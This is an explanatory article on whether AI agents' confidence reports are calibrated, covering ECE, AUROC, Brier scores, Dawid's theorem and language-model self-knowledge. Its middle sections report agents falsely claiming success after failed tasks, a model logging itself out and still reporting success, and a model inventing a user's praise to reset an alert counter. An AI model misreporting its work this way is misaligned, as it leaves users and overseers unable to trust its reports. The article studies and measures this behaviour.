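# How reliable are AI agents' reports about themselves? Self-reported confidence and external confidence scoring

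## What makes a report of confidence calibrated?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and reading the results. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and writes by repeatedly picking one. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last. When a run ends, the person who set the task wants to know whether the work is right, but checking it can take nearly as much work as doing it. With a trustworthy probability of success, that person could decide which runs to accept and which to inspect.

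Such a probability can come from the agent or from outside it. An agent asked how likely its bug fix is to pass the tests can write "90%", which is its stated confidence. Researchers also use the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text as it generates it. They ask the model whether its answer is correct and record the probability it assigns to the word "yes". In external scoring, another procedure assigns the probability without relying on the agent's report. It works from the agent's answers, the record of its actions, the activations inside its network or the state of the world after the run (such as whether a file exists or a booking went through). The same measures apply in every case, because they need only a list of probabilities and a list of outcomes.

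### A property of a series

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases given 70%, about 70% come true. Write *p* for the stated probability of success and *y* for the outcome, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Perfect calibration, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it for classifiers, then means

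$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is defined by a frequency, so it does not apply to a single report. An agent that states 90% confidence and fails may still be well calibrated, because 90% allows for one failure in ten. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, gives the example of a person who assigns a proposition a probability of 0.7 and later finds it false. That alone does not discredit the judgement. But if the same person assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out true, the judgements are poorly calibrated.

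A short series of tasks gives little evidence about whether an agent's reported confidence is calibrated. An agent with exactly a 70% chance of success on each of ten independent tasks will pass exactly seven of them only about 27% of the time.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and passes 30, and it states 60% confidence on the other 40 and passes 12. Luck doesn't explain these shortfalls. If the 60 tasks were independent and each had a 90% chance of passing, the expected number of passes would be 54, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. The actual 30 passes are more than ten standard deviations below the expected number.

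Weather forecasters worked on this problem long before anyone put it to a machine. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite W. Ernest Cooke, government astronomer of Western Australia, who in 1906 reported on 1,951 predictions, each weighted by how sure he was. The ones he marked almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, and the ones he marked doubtful 78.7%. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which introduced the field's best-known score, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. By 1967 and 1968 the US Weather Bureau was doing far better. For the nearest forecast period, the average gap between stated and observed probabilities of rain was only 0.03. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed this partly to forecasters' years of practice with probabilities.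 People in laboratory experiments, who mostly had no such practice, tended to be overconfident.

### The reliability diagram and the calibration error

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, or calibration curve. It sorts many probabilities with known outcomes into groups of similar value (bins) and plots the share of successes in each bin against the bin's average stated probability. A perfectly calibrated series falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The 100-task agent has one point at 90% stated and 50% observed and another at 60% stated and 30% observed, both well below the diagonal.

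*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) plots diagrams like this for agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with three methods of handling uncertainty and five sets of tasks, and every curve lies below the diagonal.

A reliability diagram does not show how many cases sit in each bin, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a dramatic gap may rest on a handful of tasks. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights the gaps by size. With $n$ cases in all, and $n_b$ of them in bin $b$,

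$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\,\bigr|.$$

For the 100-task agent this gives 0.6 × |0.50 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.60| = 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36, where zero would be perfect calibration. The invented agent's value is within the range of the GPT-5.1 agents, which had values from 0.24 to 0.66. The measure is older than its present name. The psychologists Adams and Adams used a "mean absolute discrepancy score" of the same form in 1961.

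Overconfidence is the mean stated probability of success minus the actual success rate. The agent's mean confidence is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% and its pass rate is 42%, so it is overconfident by 36 percentage points. This equals the ECE because confidence is too high in both bins. When confidence is too high in some bins and too low in others, the errors offset each other in the overconfidence figure but add up in the ECE. The ECE has no sign, so on its own it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues made the same complaint in 1976 about all the measures then in use.

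The measured calibration error also depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width between 0 and 1, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences between papers may not reflect real differences in calibration. Chance also pushes the error above zero, because the gaps are counted as absolute values and cannot cancel out. A perfectly calibrated agent that reports 70% confidence on each of ten tasks will show a gap of about 11 points on average. A small test can therefore make a well-calibrated agent look mediocre, though chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 36 points over 100 tasks.

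The measure spread through machine learning along with the finding that a larger, more accurate network can be worse calibrated. In 2005, researchers had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-way classification. Guo and colleagues later compared a small image classifier of an older design, a 5-layer LeNet, with a 110-layer ResNet on the same set of pictures. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Their proposed explanation was that the training objective penalises a low probability on the right label. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by raising its confidence, and a larger network has more room to do so. They did not claim to have shown causation, and the pattern does not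 always hold. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration methods, cites a comparison in which later image architectures combined high accuracy with good calibration.

### Telling passes from failures

An agent can easily get a perfect ECE without distinguishing its successes from its failures. Suppose another agent attempts the same 100 tasks with the same results and states 42% every time. All its reports fall in one bin, the success rate in that bin is 42%, and the ECE is 0. But the reports don't help anyone decide which runs to inspect. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) gives the example of a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated, but the forecasts are useless to anyone who already knows that frequency.

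What the constant agent lacks is discrimination, the ability of a score to rank successes above failures, whatever the size of the numbers. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a tool from research on signal detection. The curve itself matters less here than the meaning of the area, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists. Draw one success and one failure at random. The area is the chance that the success has the higher score, with ties counting half:

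$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{pass}} > s_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{pass}} = s_{\text{fail}}).$$

In the worked example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-category scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each abnormal scan with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs, and the reader rated the abnormal scan higher in 89.3% of them, counting ties as half. This percentage depends only on the order of the ratings, so relabelling the five categories without changing their order would not affect it.

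The 100-task agent has 42 passes and 58 failures, which make 2,436 pairs of one pass and one failure. The pass has the higher confidence in 840 pairs (30 passes at 90% times 28 failures at 60%), the two are tied in 1,236, and the failure has the higher confidence in 360. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (840 + 618) / 2,436, or about 0.60. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does the constant agent, since all its pairs are ties.

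An agent can also discriminate well without being calibrated. Imagine a third agent, again with the same results, that states 90% on every task it passes and 80% on every task it fails. Its AUROC is 1, the maximum, and anyone who knew what the two numbers meant could separate its passes from its failures without a mistake. Taken at face value, though, its reports are off by 80 points on each of the 58 failures, and its ECE is 0.51.

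In practice, a method can rank answers well but give poorly calibrated confidence scores. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested several ways of predicting whether a language model's answers are right. On database queries written by the model Llama3.1-8B, an untrained method that uses the token probability of "yes" reached an AUROC of 0.891 with an ECE of 0.352. A predictor trained on that model's past results ranked the queries only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.901, but its ECE was 0.028, so nearly all the improvement was in calibration.

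The best way to ask for confidence can also depend on whether the goal is discrimination or calibration. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a run. Estimates made before the run tended to discriminate better than an ordinary review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. The best calibration came from a prompt that framed the review as a search for bugs. Psychologists also distinguish these two qualities. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and calibration "metacognitive calibration".

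### One score for both

Brier wanted a way of grading forecasts that would give a forecaster no reason to write down anything except an honest opinion. His score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. Brier's original version summed over both possible outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice those of the form now in common use. Suppose the true chance of success is *q* and the agent states *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*, so both exaggerating and hedging worsen the score on average. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and the property is why such scores can also serve as rewards in training.

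At 90% confidence, the 100-task agent's 30 passes have a squared error of 0.01 each and its 30 failures 0.81 each. At 60%, the 12 passes have a squared error of 0.16 each and the 28 failures 0.36 each. The errors total 36.6, which over 100 tasks gives a Brier score of 0.366, where lower is better. The constant agent scores 0.244. An agent that reported 50% on every task would score 0.25, the value that Kadavath and colleagues give as chance level. The 100-task agent's reports carry some information about which tasks it passed, but they score worse than chance.

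The reason becomes visible when the score comes apart. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every strictly proper score is the sum of a term for calibration and a term for what they called refinement, which measures how far the forecaster sorts occasions into groups with success rates near 0 or 1. For the Brier score, if all the reports in a bin are identical,

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(p_b - a_b)^2 + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,a_b(1 - a_b),$$

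where $p_b$ is the stated probability in bin $b$ and $a_b$ the success rate there. The left-hand sum is the calibration term. It is zero for a calibrated series, and the right-hand sum is zero only if every bin holds nothing but passes or nothing but failures.

| | 90% or 60% | always 42% | 90% on passes, 80% on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 78% | 42% | 84% |
| Pass rate | 42% | 42% | 42% |
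| ECE | 0.36 | 0 | 0.51 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.366 | 0.244 | 0.375 |
| of which calibration | 0.132 | 0 | 0.375 |
| of which refinement | 0.234 | 0.244 | 0 |

On refinement alone, the 100-task agent does slightly better than the constant one, 0.234 against 0.244. Recalibrating it so that its 90% became 50% and its 60% became 30% would give it a Brier score of 0.234. The last column shows why the Brier score should not be quoted by itself. An agent that hardly sorts its runs and an agent that sorts them perfectly get almost the same score, the first because of poor refinement and the second because of poor calibration.

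Brier scores also depend on task difficulty. An agent that always states its average pass rate *r* scores *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.244 at a pass rate of 42% and 0.09 at a pass rate of 10%. An agent that nearly always fails a test can therefore easily get a low Brier score, so its score should be compared with that of a constant forecast on the same tasks. Brier made this comparison in 1950 for ten rain forecasts. It rained three times, so the best constant forecast, 30%, would have scored 0.42 on his scale, which doubles the scores above, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

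Calibration is a weaker test of expertise than refinement, which reflects how well a forecaster sorts cases by outcome. Foster and Hart note in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can always make the calibration term of the Brier score arbitrarily small, and they recommend judging forecasters by the full score because it also includes refinement. An agent's user may still need calibration, depending on the decision. Ranking the runs correctly is enough for a user choosing which tenth of them to check by hand, but a user deciding whether to deploy a change unchecked, when a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, needs to know whether 90% confidence means success 90% of the time.

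### Which series?

Calibration is a property of a series of reports, so an agent can be calibrated over all its tasks but not on subsets of them. The constant agent, which reports 42% on every task, is an example. The pass rate was 50% on the 60 tasks that the first agent marked 90%, so 42% was 8 points too low. On the other 40 tasks, the pass rate was 30%, so 42% was 12 points too high. The two errors cancel when weighted by the number of tasks.

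Studies of people have found the same pattern. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1960 study in which five listeners tried to identify words through noise and rated their confidence. All five appeared well calibrated on average across the words, but they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about easy ones. Clinicians and students who judged psychiatric test profiles in 1962 were overconfident in general, but not on the easy profiles, where they were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. An agent's record on one mix of tasks is therefore weak evidence about its calibration on a harder mix or on a single kind of task.

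Even the constant agent needed someone to know that the pass rate would be 42%. Brier advised weather forecasters who had no skill at predicting a particular day to fall back on the climate record, which a weather service keeps. Xiao and colleagues observe that human forecasters improve by logging their predictions and correcting for the biases they find, whereas current language models generally start a task with no built-in record of their past performance.

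## What can an agent know about whether it has passed an assessment?

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. It edits the code, runs the 14 tests that came with the project and gets a message that all of them passed. It submits the fix, and a grading program runs more tests, which the agent cannot see. Next week the project's maintainer will decide whether to accept the change. These three assessments differ in what the agent can know about whether it has passed.

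The agent can read the result of the project's own tests in its context, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next words. The context consists of the instructions, the agent's earlier output and whatever its tools have returned. If someone asked whether those 14 tests had passed and the agent answered "80%", it would be making a reading error, even if the answer sounded modest.

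The unseen tests also have a result once the grading program finishes. If they give the same verdict on every run, the submitted code already determines that result, and anyone with access to the grader can look it up. The agent lacks that access, so it is uncertain about a result that is fixed.

The maintainer has yet to reach a verdict, which will depend on the code and on later events, such as whether somebody else submits a better fix. An agent estimating its chance of success in the middle of a run is in a similar position, because its remaining steps will affect the result. Its estimate should allow for mistakes it has yet to make or find.

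A result in the context can also go out of date. If the agent edits the code again after running the 14 tests, the message describes an earlier version of the program. The agent doesn't know whether the current version would pass until it reruns the tests.

Sometimes an agent has to guess whether it is being assessed at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' safety tests, describes how Anthropic searched their training runs for reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. Early in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, most long coding runs contained such reasoning. A model in that position has to estimate both what the grader will check and whether its work will pass.

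### A probability that depends on the evidence

A result in the context needs no probability, but an unseen or undecided one does. The right target for the agent's report is

$$q = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid E),$$

where *E* is everything the agent has seen: the task, the files it opened, the errors it hit, the tests it ran. An agent that always reported *q* would be calibrated, because 70% of the cases in which *q* is 70% end in a pass. Reporting some other number *p* would raise its expected Brier score by exactly (*p* − *q*)².

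The target depends on the evidence. Somebody who has seen the grader's output should say 0% or 100%, while the agent may rightly say 70% about the same code. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) warned against treating a rain forecast as an estimate of some "true" probability of rain on that day. One could try to define that probability by collecting all the days that were identical in every relevant respect, but Dawid doubted that different forecasters would agree on which days those were. Agent runs raise the same difficulty because two runs rarely leave the same record, so nobody can observe *q* for a single run.

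"I do not know whether I passed" can be a true and honest answer when the agent hasn't seen the result or the result is undecided. But it isn't calibrated uncertainty, because it gives no probability to compare with how often the agent passes. It shouldn't be read as 50% either, since not knowing is compatible with almost any probability. The holder of a lottery ticket does not know before the draw that the ticket will lose, although the chance of winning may be one in ten million. If the agent gives the same answer after every run, the answer also does not vary with the evidence.

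Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks with unseen tests and passes 40. The visible tests passed on 50 of the attempts, and 36 of those also passed the unseen tests. Of the 50 attempts where the visible tests failed, only 4 passed the unseen ones. An agent that says "I do not know" every time has said nothing false, but its answers don't help anyone choose which runs to inspect. An agent that reports its 40% pass rate every time is calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24, but is no more help with that choice. An agent that bases its report on the visible tests, giving 72% when they passed and 8% when they failed, is equally well calibrated and improves the Brier score to 0.138, with an AUROC of 0.83.

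The phrase "I do not know" can be informative if an agent writes it after some runs and "I passed" after others. A user who logged the outcomes might find that the pass rate differed between the two phrases, and could then assign a probability of passing to each. Those probabilities would come from the log, with the agent's words serving only as labels.

### What a claim of success is worth

The same reasoning applies when an agent reports only that it passed. How much that report should change the reader's belief depends on how often the agent says it passed after passing and how often it says so after failing.

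Take an agent that passes 40% of its tasks, and that says "passed" after 95% of its passes and 90% of its failures. In 1,000 runs there are 400 passes and 600 failures. The agent claims success after 380 of the passes and 540 of the failures, so the probability that a run with such a claim really passed is

$$\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{“passed”}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.40}{0.95 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.60} = \frac{380}{920} \approx 41\%.$$

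Before the agent claimed to have passed, the reader put the probability of a pass at 40%. The agent makes this claim after 95% of its passes and 90% of its failures. The claim's strength as evidence depends only on the ratio of these rates, which is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it should barely change the reader's estimate.

The absence of a claim is more informative, but it occurs in only 8% of runs. It follows 20 passes and 60 failures, so it lowers the probability of a pass from 40% to 25%. For a claim to raise that probability from 40% to 90%, the agent could make it after no more than about 7% of its failures. The useful measure is therefore the rate of false claims among failed runs. The share of all runs that end in a false claim is not a substitute, because it can be low for an agent that seldom fails, even if that agent never admits a failure.

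Real agents can come close to the invented one. A developer described on an online forum 160 runs of a browser agent, a program in which a language model operates web pages. The developer ran each of two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times on each of four tasks. When the agent stopped, a separate program compared the state of the page with a success condition that the developer had set beforehand and never showed to the agent. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent reported success but the check found failure.

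| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a set number of elements | 18 | 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 | 19 |
| Delete down to one element | 12 | 2 |

These add up to 91 false reports of success. No run ended with an honest report of failure. Five more runs, all by Mistral Small on the deletion task, reached the step limit without a conclusion. The remaining 64 runs succeeded, so the pass rate was 40%. Of the 155 runs that ended in a claim of success, 41% had succeeded. Both percentages happen to match those of the invented agent.

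The pooled figure combines tasks with very different results. Every claim of success on the login task was true, but only 1 in 40 was true on the task with changing controls. A reader could therefore judge the agent's chance of success far better from knowing which task it had attempted than from knowing only that it had claimed success.

In a separate condition, the developer ended the session halfway through the task by clearing the browser's cookies and reloading the page, which brought back the login page. Mistral Small reported honestly in 18 of these 20 runs. In the developer's interpretation, the agents reported failure when it was obvious and never when it was subtle. A false-claim rate measured on one kind of failure may therefore not predict the rate for another.

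On the login task, a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, entered the name and password, clicked the button and correctly noted that a "Logout" link meant the login had worked. It then clicked the link, which logged it out, and finally reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." This failure occurred in 34 of 89 runs, with rates from 10% to 60% across sessions. The context contained everything needed for a correct answer, so better calibration about unseen results would not have helped.

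The developer then put three dummy links at the top of the page, which moved the logout link away from the position the agent tended to click. After this change, the agent made no false reports in 26 runs. It was no better at recognising that it had finished, and its claims were true only because the stray click no longer did any harm. An agent can make fewer false claims because its environment has become easier, as well as because it reports more accurately.

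The experiment is weak evidence for any general rate. One person designed, ran and checked it, nobody else has repeated it, and the developer's own software produced five measurement errors that had to be corrected. It covered only eight combinations of task and model, and neither model is close to the best of late 2026. The service that produced the Llama result has withdrawn the model, so the result can't be repeated there. The experiment does show that an agent can falsely claim success after nearly every failure, on tasks where looking at the page would have exposed the false claims.

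### What AI companies measure

The companies that build the strongest models now test for false claims of success, though they mostly count something narrower than a wrong answer to "did you pass?". Anthropic ran a classifier over its models' training runs to find final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In the environments that the compared models shared, the classifier flagged 0.59% of runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared, and 0.18% of runs by Claude Mythos 5.1. Other recent models fell between 0.16% and 0.30%.

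Several things besides model quality contribute to the gap between 0.18% and the browser agents' 57%. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it will miss others. The 0.18% is also a share of all runs, including those that succeeded. If 30% of runs had failed, to pick an illustrative figure, it would be 0.6% of failures. The most important difference is that the classifier looks for contradictions between the report and the model's own actions. It is meant to flag a model that says it ran the tests when it didn't, but not one that ran every available test, sincerely reported that the fix works and then failed the unseen tests. The measurement therefore covers only facts already in the agent's context, and a model could score zero on it while being badly overconfident about everything else.

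A more relevant measurement in the same document used about 4,100 simulated sessions per model. One model probed the model being tested, and another graded the tested model's behaviour, including whether it claimed that a task was "complete, successful, or verified" when it was not. Mythos 5.1 did this less than earlier models. Anthropic treats such scores as useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on which scenarios it chose.

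Monitoring of use by Anthropic staff also found an agent that invented its own status. Fable 5.1 was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reported that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Erratic behaviour of this general kind appeared in fewer than 0.001% of monitored outputs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of misleading final reports on coding tasks, including false claims that actions were completed or results verified. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, the task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol was ten times as likely to leave out that the tool was missing. These ratios are good evidence of progress between models, but a user can't judge from them how far to trust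 a particular claim, because a fall from 80% to 20% and a fall from 4% to 1% are both fourfold. OpenAI does not expect the rates in the coding test to match ordinary use, because it chose tasks that provoke dishonest reports and left out the standard instructions that discourage them.

To test a more ordinary mix of work, OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks and had each model produce a new final turn. A monitoring system flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of the tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as examples of this category, but it includes other things, so false claims of success account for only part of those percentages.

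The calculation above requires the rate of false claims among failed runs, and none of these figures measures that. To find it for a given agent, someone has to run the agent on tasks with an independent check, as in the browser experiment, and count how many of the failed runs include a false claim.

### Belief in one's own calibration

A user who distrusts a bare "passed" might ask the agent for a probability, and then ask whether its probabilities are reliable. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns the outcome of each event before forecasting the next is certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no combination of bets they consider fair is guaranteed to lose money.

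Number the tasks 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before task *i* the forecaster knows the results of all earlier tasks and states $p_i$, its probability that the outcome $y_i$ will be 1. Somebody now selects tasks for a check, by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. The rule might be "every task with a forecast near 70%" or "every task that follows a pass". (A rule that could look at the outcome might select only failures, and no forecaster would survive it.) Among the tasks selected up to task *k*, let $\bar y_k$ be the share of passes and $\bar p_k$ the average forecast. If the selection never runs out, then

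$$\Pi\bigl(\bar y_k - \bar p_k \to 0\bigr) = 1,$$

where Π is the forecaster's own probability distribution.

The proof uses the fact that, according to Π, $p_i$ is the expected value of $y_i$ given everything known beforehand. Each error $y_i - p_i$ therefore has an expected value of zero, whatever the earlier errors were. Consider the sum of the selected errors after dividing the first by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most ¼, so the variance of this sum can never exceed ¼(1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. Because each term has zero expectation given the earlier ones, the sum is a martingale, and a martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite value with probability one. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the selected errors shrinks to zero.

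The whole argument uses only the forecaster's own probability distribution, Π. The theorem therefore describes what the forecaster must believe, which may not match what happens. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, gave the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. That person is coherent, and so is certain of being calibrated, but a few days of ordinary weather would show that the forecasts are worthless.

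An agent's belief in its own calibration therefore can't count as evidence of calibration. If every coherent forecaster holds this belief, then good and bad forecasters hold it equally often, and the ratio that governed the claim "passed" is exactly 1. Language models may well not be coherent, so the theorem may not apply to them directly. An incoherent agent's opinion of its own calibration might correlate with its actual calibration, but only a record of outcomes could show this, and that record would be enough to assess the agent's calibration without its opinion.

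Dawid found his own result troubling. Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's temperature, a value it thinks is as likely to be too high as too low, and over many days 80% of the temperatures turn out higher. Anyone else would conclude that the forecasts are too low. But the forecaster has already used all the past temperatures to set tomorrow's median, so to stay coherent it must attribute the errors to chance. A forecaster that corrects its sequential forecasts using its own calibration record is, in Dawid's words, "being incoherent". He thought a rational person should never give zero probability to something as ordinary as being miscalibrated, and the theorem made him less confident that coherence was the right standard everywhere.

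Kadane accepted the theorem but disagreed that it was cause for alarm. He pointed out that no finite run of errors contradicts a belief about the infinite long run, and that Dawid had not said what finite run should make a forecaster give up. He also observed that the theorem makes strong assumptions. Its forecaster never forgets a relevant event and has decided in advance how to respond to every possible piece of future news, and no person meets that description.

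The paradox matters little to the user of an agent. Dawid remarked that it would be harmless if the forecaster were a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. People use such a system tentatively and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. A user who finds that an agent is right only half the time when it reports 90% confidence can read those reports as 50%, since the user never had to adopt the agent's probabilities.

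### Calibration without trust, and the need for results

Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened by taking account of its own record as it went along, but he left the question open. Oakes (1985) proved it impossible in a one-page article, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. For any such forecaster, there is a possible world in which the probability of each event depends on the forecast. When the forecast *x* is at most ½, the event has probability *x* + ½, and when *x* is above ½, it has probability 1 − *x*. Events forecast at 30% therefore happen 80% of the time, and events forecast at 90% happen 10% of the time. No forecast equals the probability it produces, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value it keeps using.

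*Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) showed a way around the obstacle. Foster and Vohra treated forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, which chooses the outcomes. Nature can work out the next forecast if the forecaster follows a fixed rule, and then choose the outcome the forecast rated less likely. But a forecaster that picks partly at random can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as it likes. Suppose Nature wants the event to happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster chooses at random between 49% and 51%, Nature must choose the outcome without knowing which number will appear.

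The guarantee only holds over many forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that several randomised methods have a calibration error that shrinks as 1/√*T* over *T* forecasts, and they proved that this rate is the best possible in general. At that rate, halving the error takes about four times as many forecasts. Few graders try to thwart an agent's forecasts, so calibration is usually easier in practice than in the game.

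Foster and Vohra's forecaster gets its calibration from past outcomes, and it needs neither insight into the events nor a belief that it will be calibrated. Dawid's forecaster, by contrast, believes it will be calibrated but has no guarantee of it. Both see the result of one event before they forecast the next, but an agent whose work goes to an unseen grader often never learns the result.

In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) reviewed what happens without that feedback. They considered sets of events that the forecaster regards as interchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated on such a set only if it also regards the events as independent.

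Tasks that share a grader are seldom independent in this sense. Suppose an agent submits 100 similar pieces of code and is unsure whether it has read one ambiguous instruction the way the grader does. If it has, each piece has a 90% chance of passing; if not, 50%. The agent considers both cases equally likely, so the right probability for each piece, given its evidence, is 70%. But the agent can work out in advance that the overall pass rate will be close to either 90% or 50%, so if it reports 70% for every piece, its reports will be about 20 points too low or too high.

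Feedback would quickly remove most of the error. If the agent learned each result before its next report, and nine of the first ten pieces passed, the probability that it had read the instruction correctly would rise from 50% to about 98%. It should then report an 89% chance that the eleventh piece will pass. An agent that starts each task with no record of its earlier results has to keep reporting 70%.

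## Do language models know which questions they can answer?

Even without a record of its earlier results, an agent can report different probabilities for different tasks if something in the task or the model indicates which ones it will get right. Most research on this uses single questions with known answers because researchers can easily check thousands of responses.

One such question asks in what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned Richard Serra to make a "splash piece". *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered 1961, when the right answer is 1969, and put its confidence at 75%. The 75% is one of several numbers a researcher could have taken from the model.

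### Four ways to get a number

The token probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as it writes the answer. If it gives "19" a probability of 0.8 and then "61" a probability of 0.5, the probability of "1961" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This measure works badly for free-form answers, because the probability is split between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "1961" and "It was 1961". Researchers therefore use multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter, or have the model answer many times and count how often each meaning comes up.

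P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues usually used answers that the same model had written.

A model can estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", without a proposed answer, but it needs training to do so. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the network, had the model answer each training question 30 times, and trained the output to predict the share of right answers. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was two thirds. The target measures how often the model is right, which can differ from whether it knows the answer. For example, a model that picks a number at random when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four.

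A model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates any other text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the stated confidence *c* as a draw from the distribution π(*c* | *x*, *r*, *a*), where *x* is the question, *r* the model's reasoning and *a* its answer. The "75" therefore need not match the probability of 0.4 that the model gave to "1961".

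### Calibration after pretraining

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the models had only been pretrained, which means trained to predict the next token of a very large body of text. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, provided the prompt labeled the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. Calibration was good even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

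The question format mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing listed options seems easier for a model than judging whether any of them is right.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated. On short-answer tasks, it improved further when the prompt also included several of the model's other answers to the same question.

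P(IK) worked well on the kind of question used to train it but lost its calibration on other kinds. The table compares two 52-billion-parameter models, one trained to predict P(IK) on trivia only and the other on the first four tasks. Each cell gives the AUROC for separating questions the model usually gets right from the rest, followed by the Brier score.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
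|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

In arithmetic, the trivia-trained model ranked the questions very well, but its calibration didn't carry over, and its Brier score was more than four times that of the model that had trained on arithmetic. It gave low probabilities to almost all the passages. Errors on new tasks were mostly underconfidence, but on the word problems, which neither model had trained on, the trivia-trained model was underconfident and the more broadly trained model was overconfident. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document relevant to a trivia question, even though the training had used only questions without documents.

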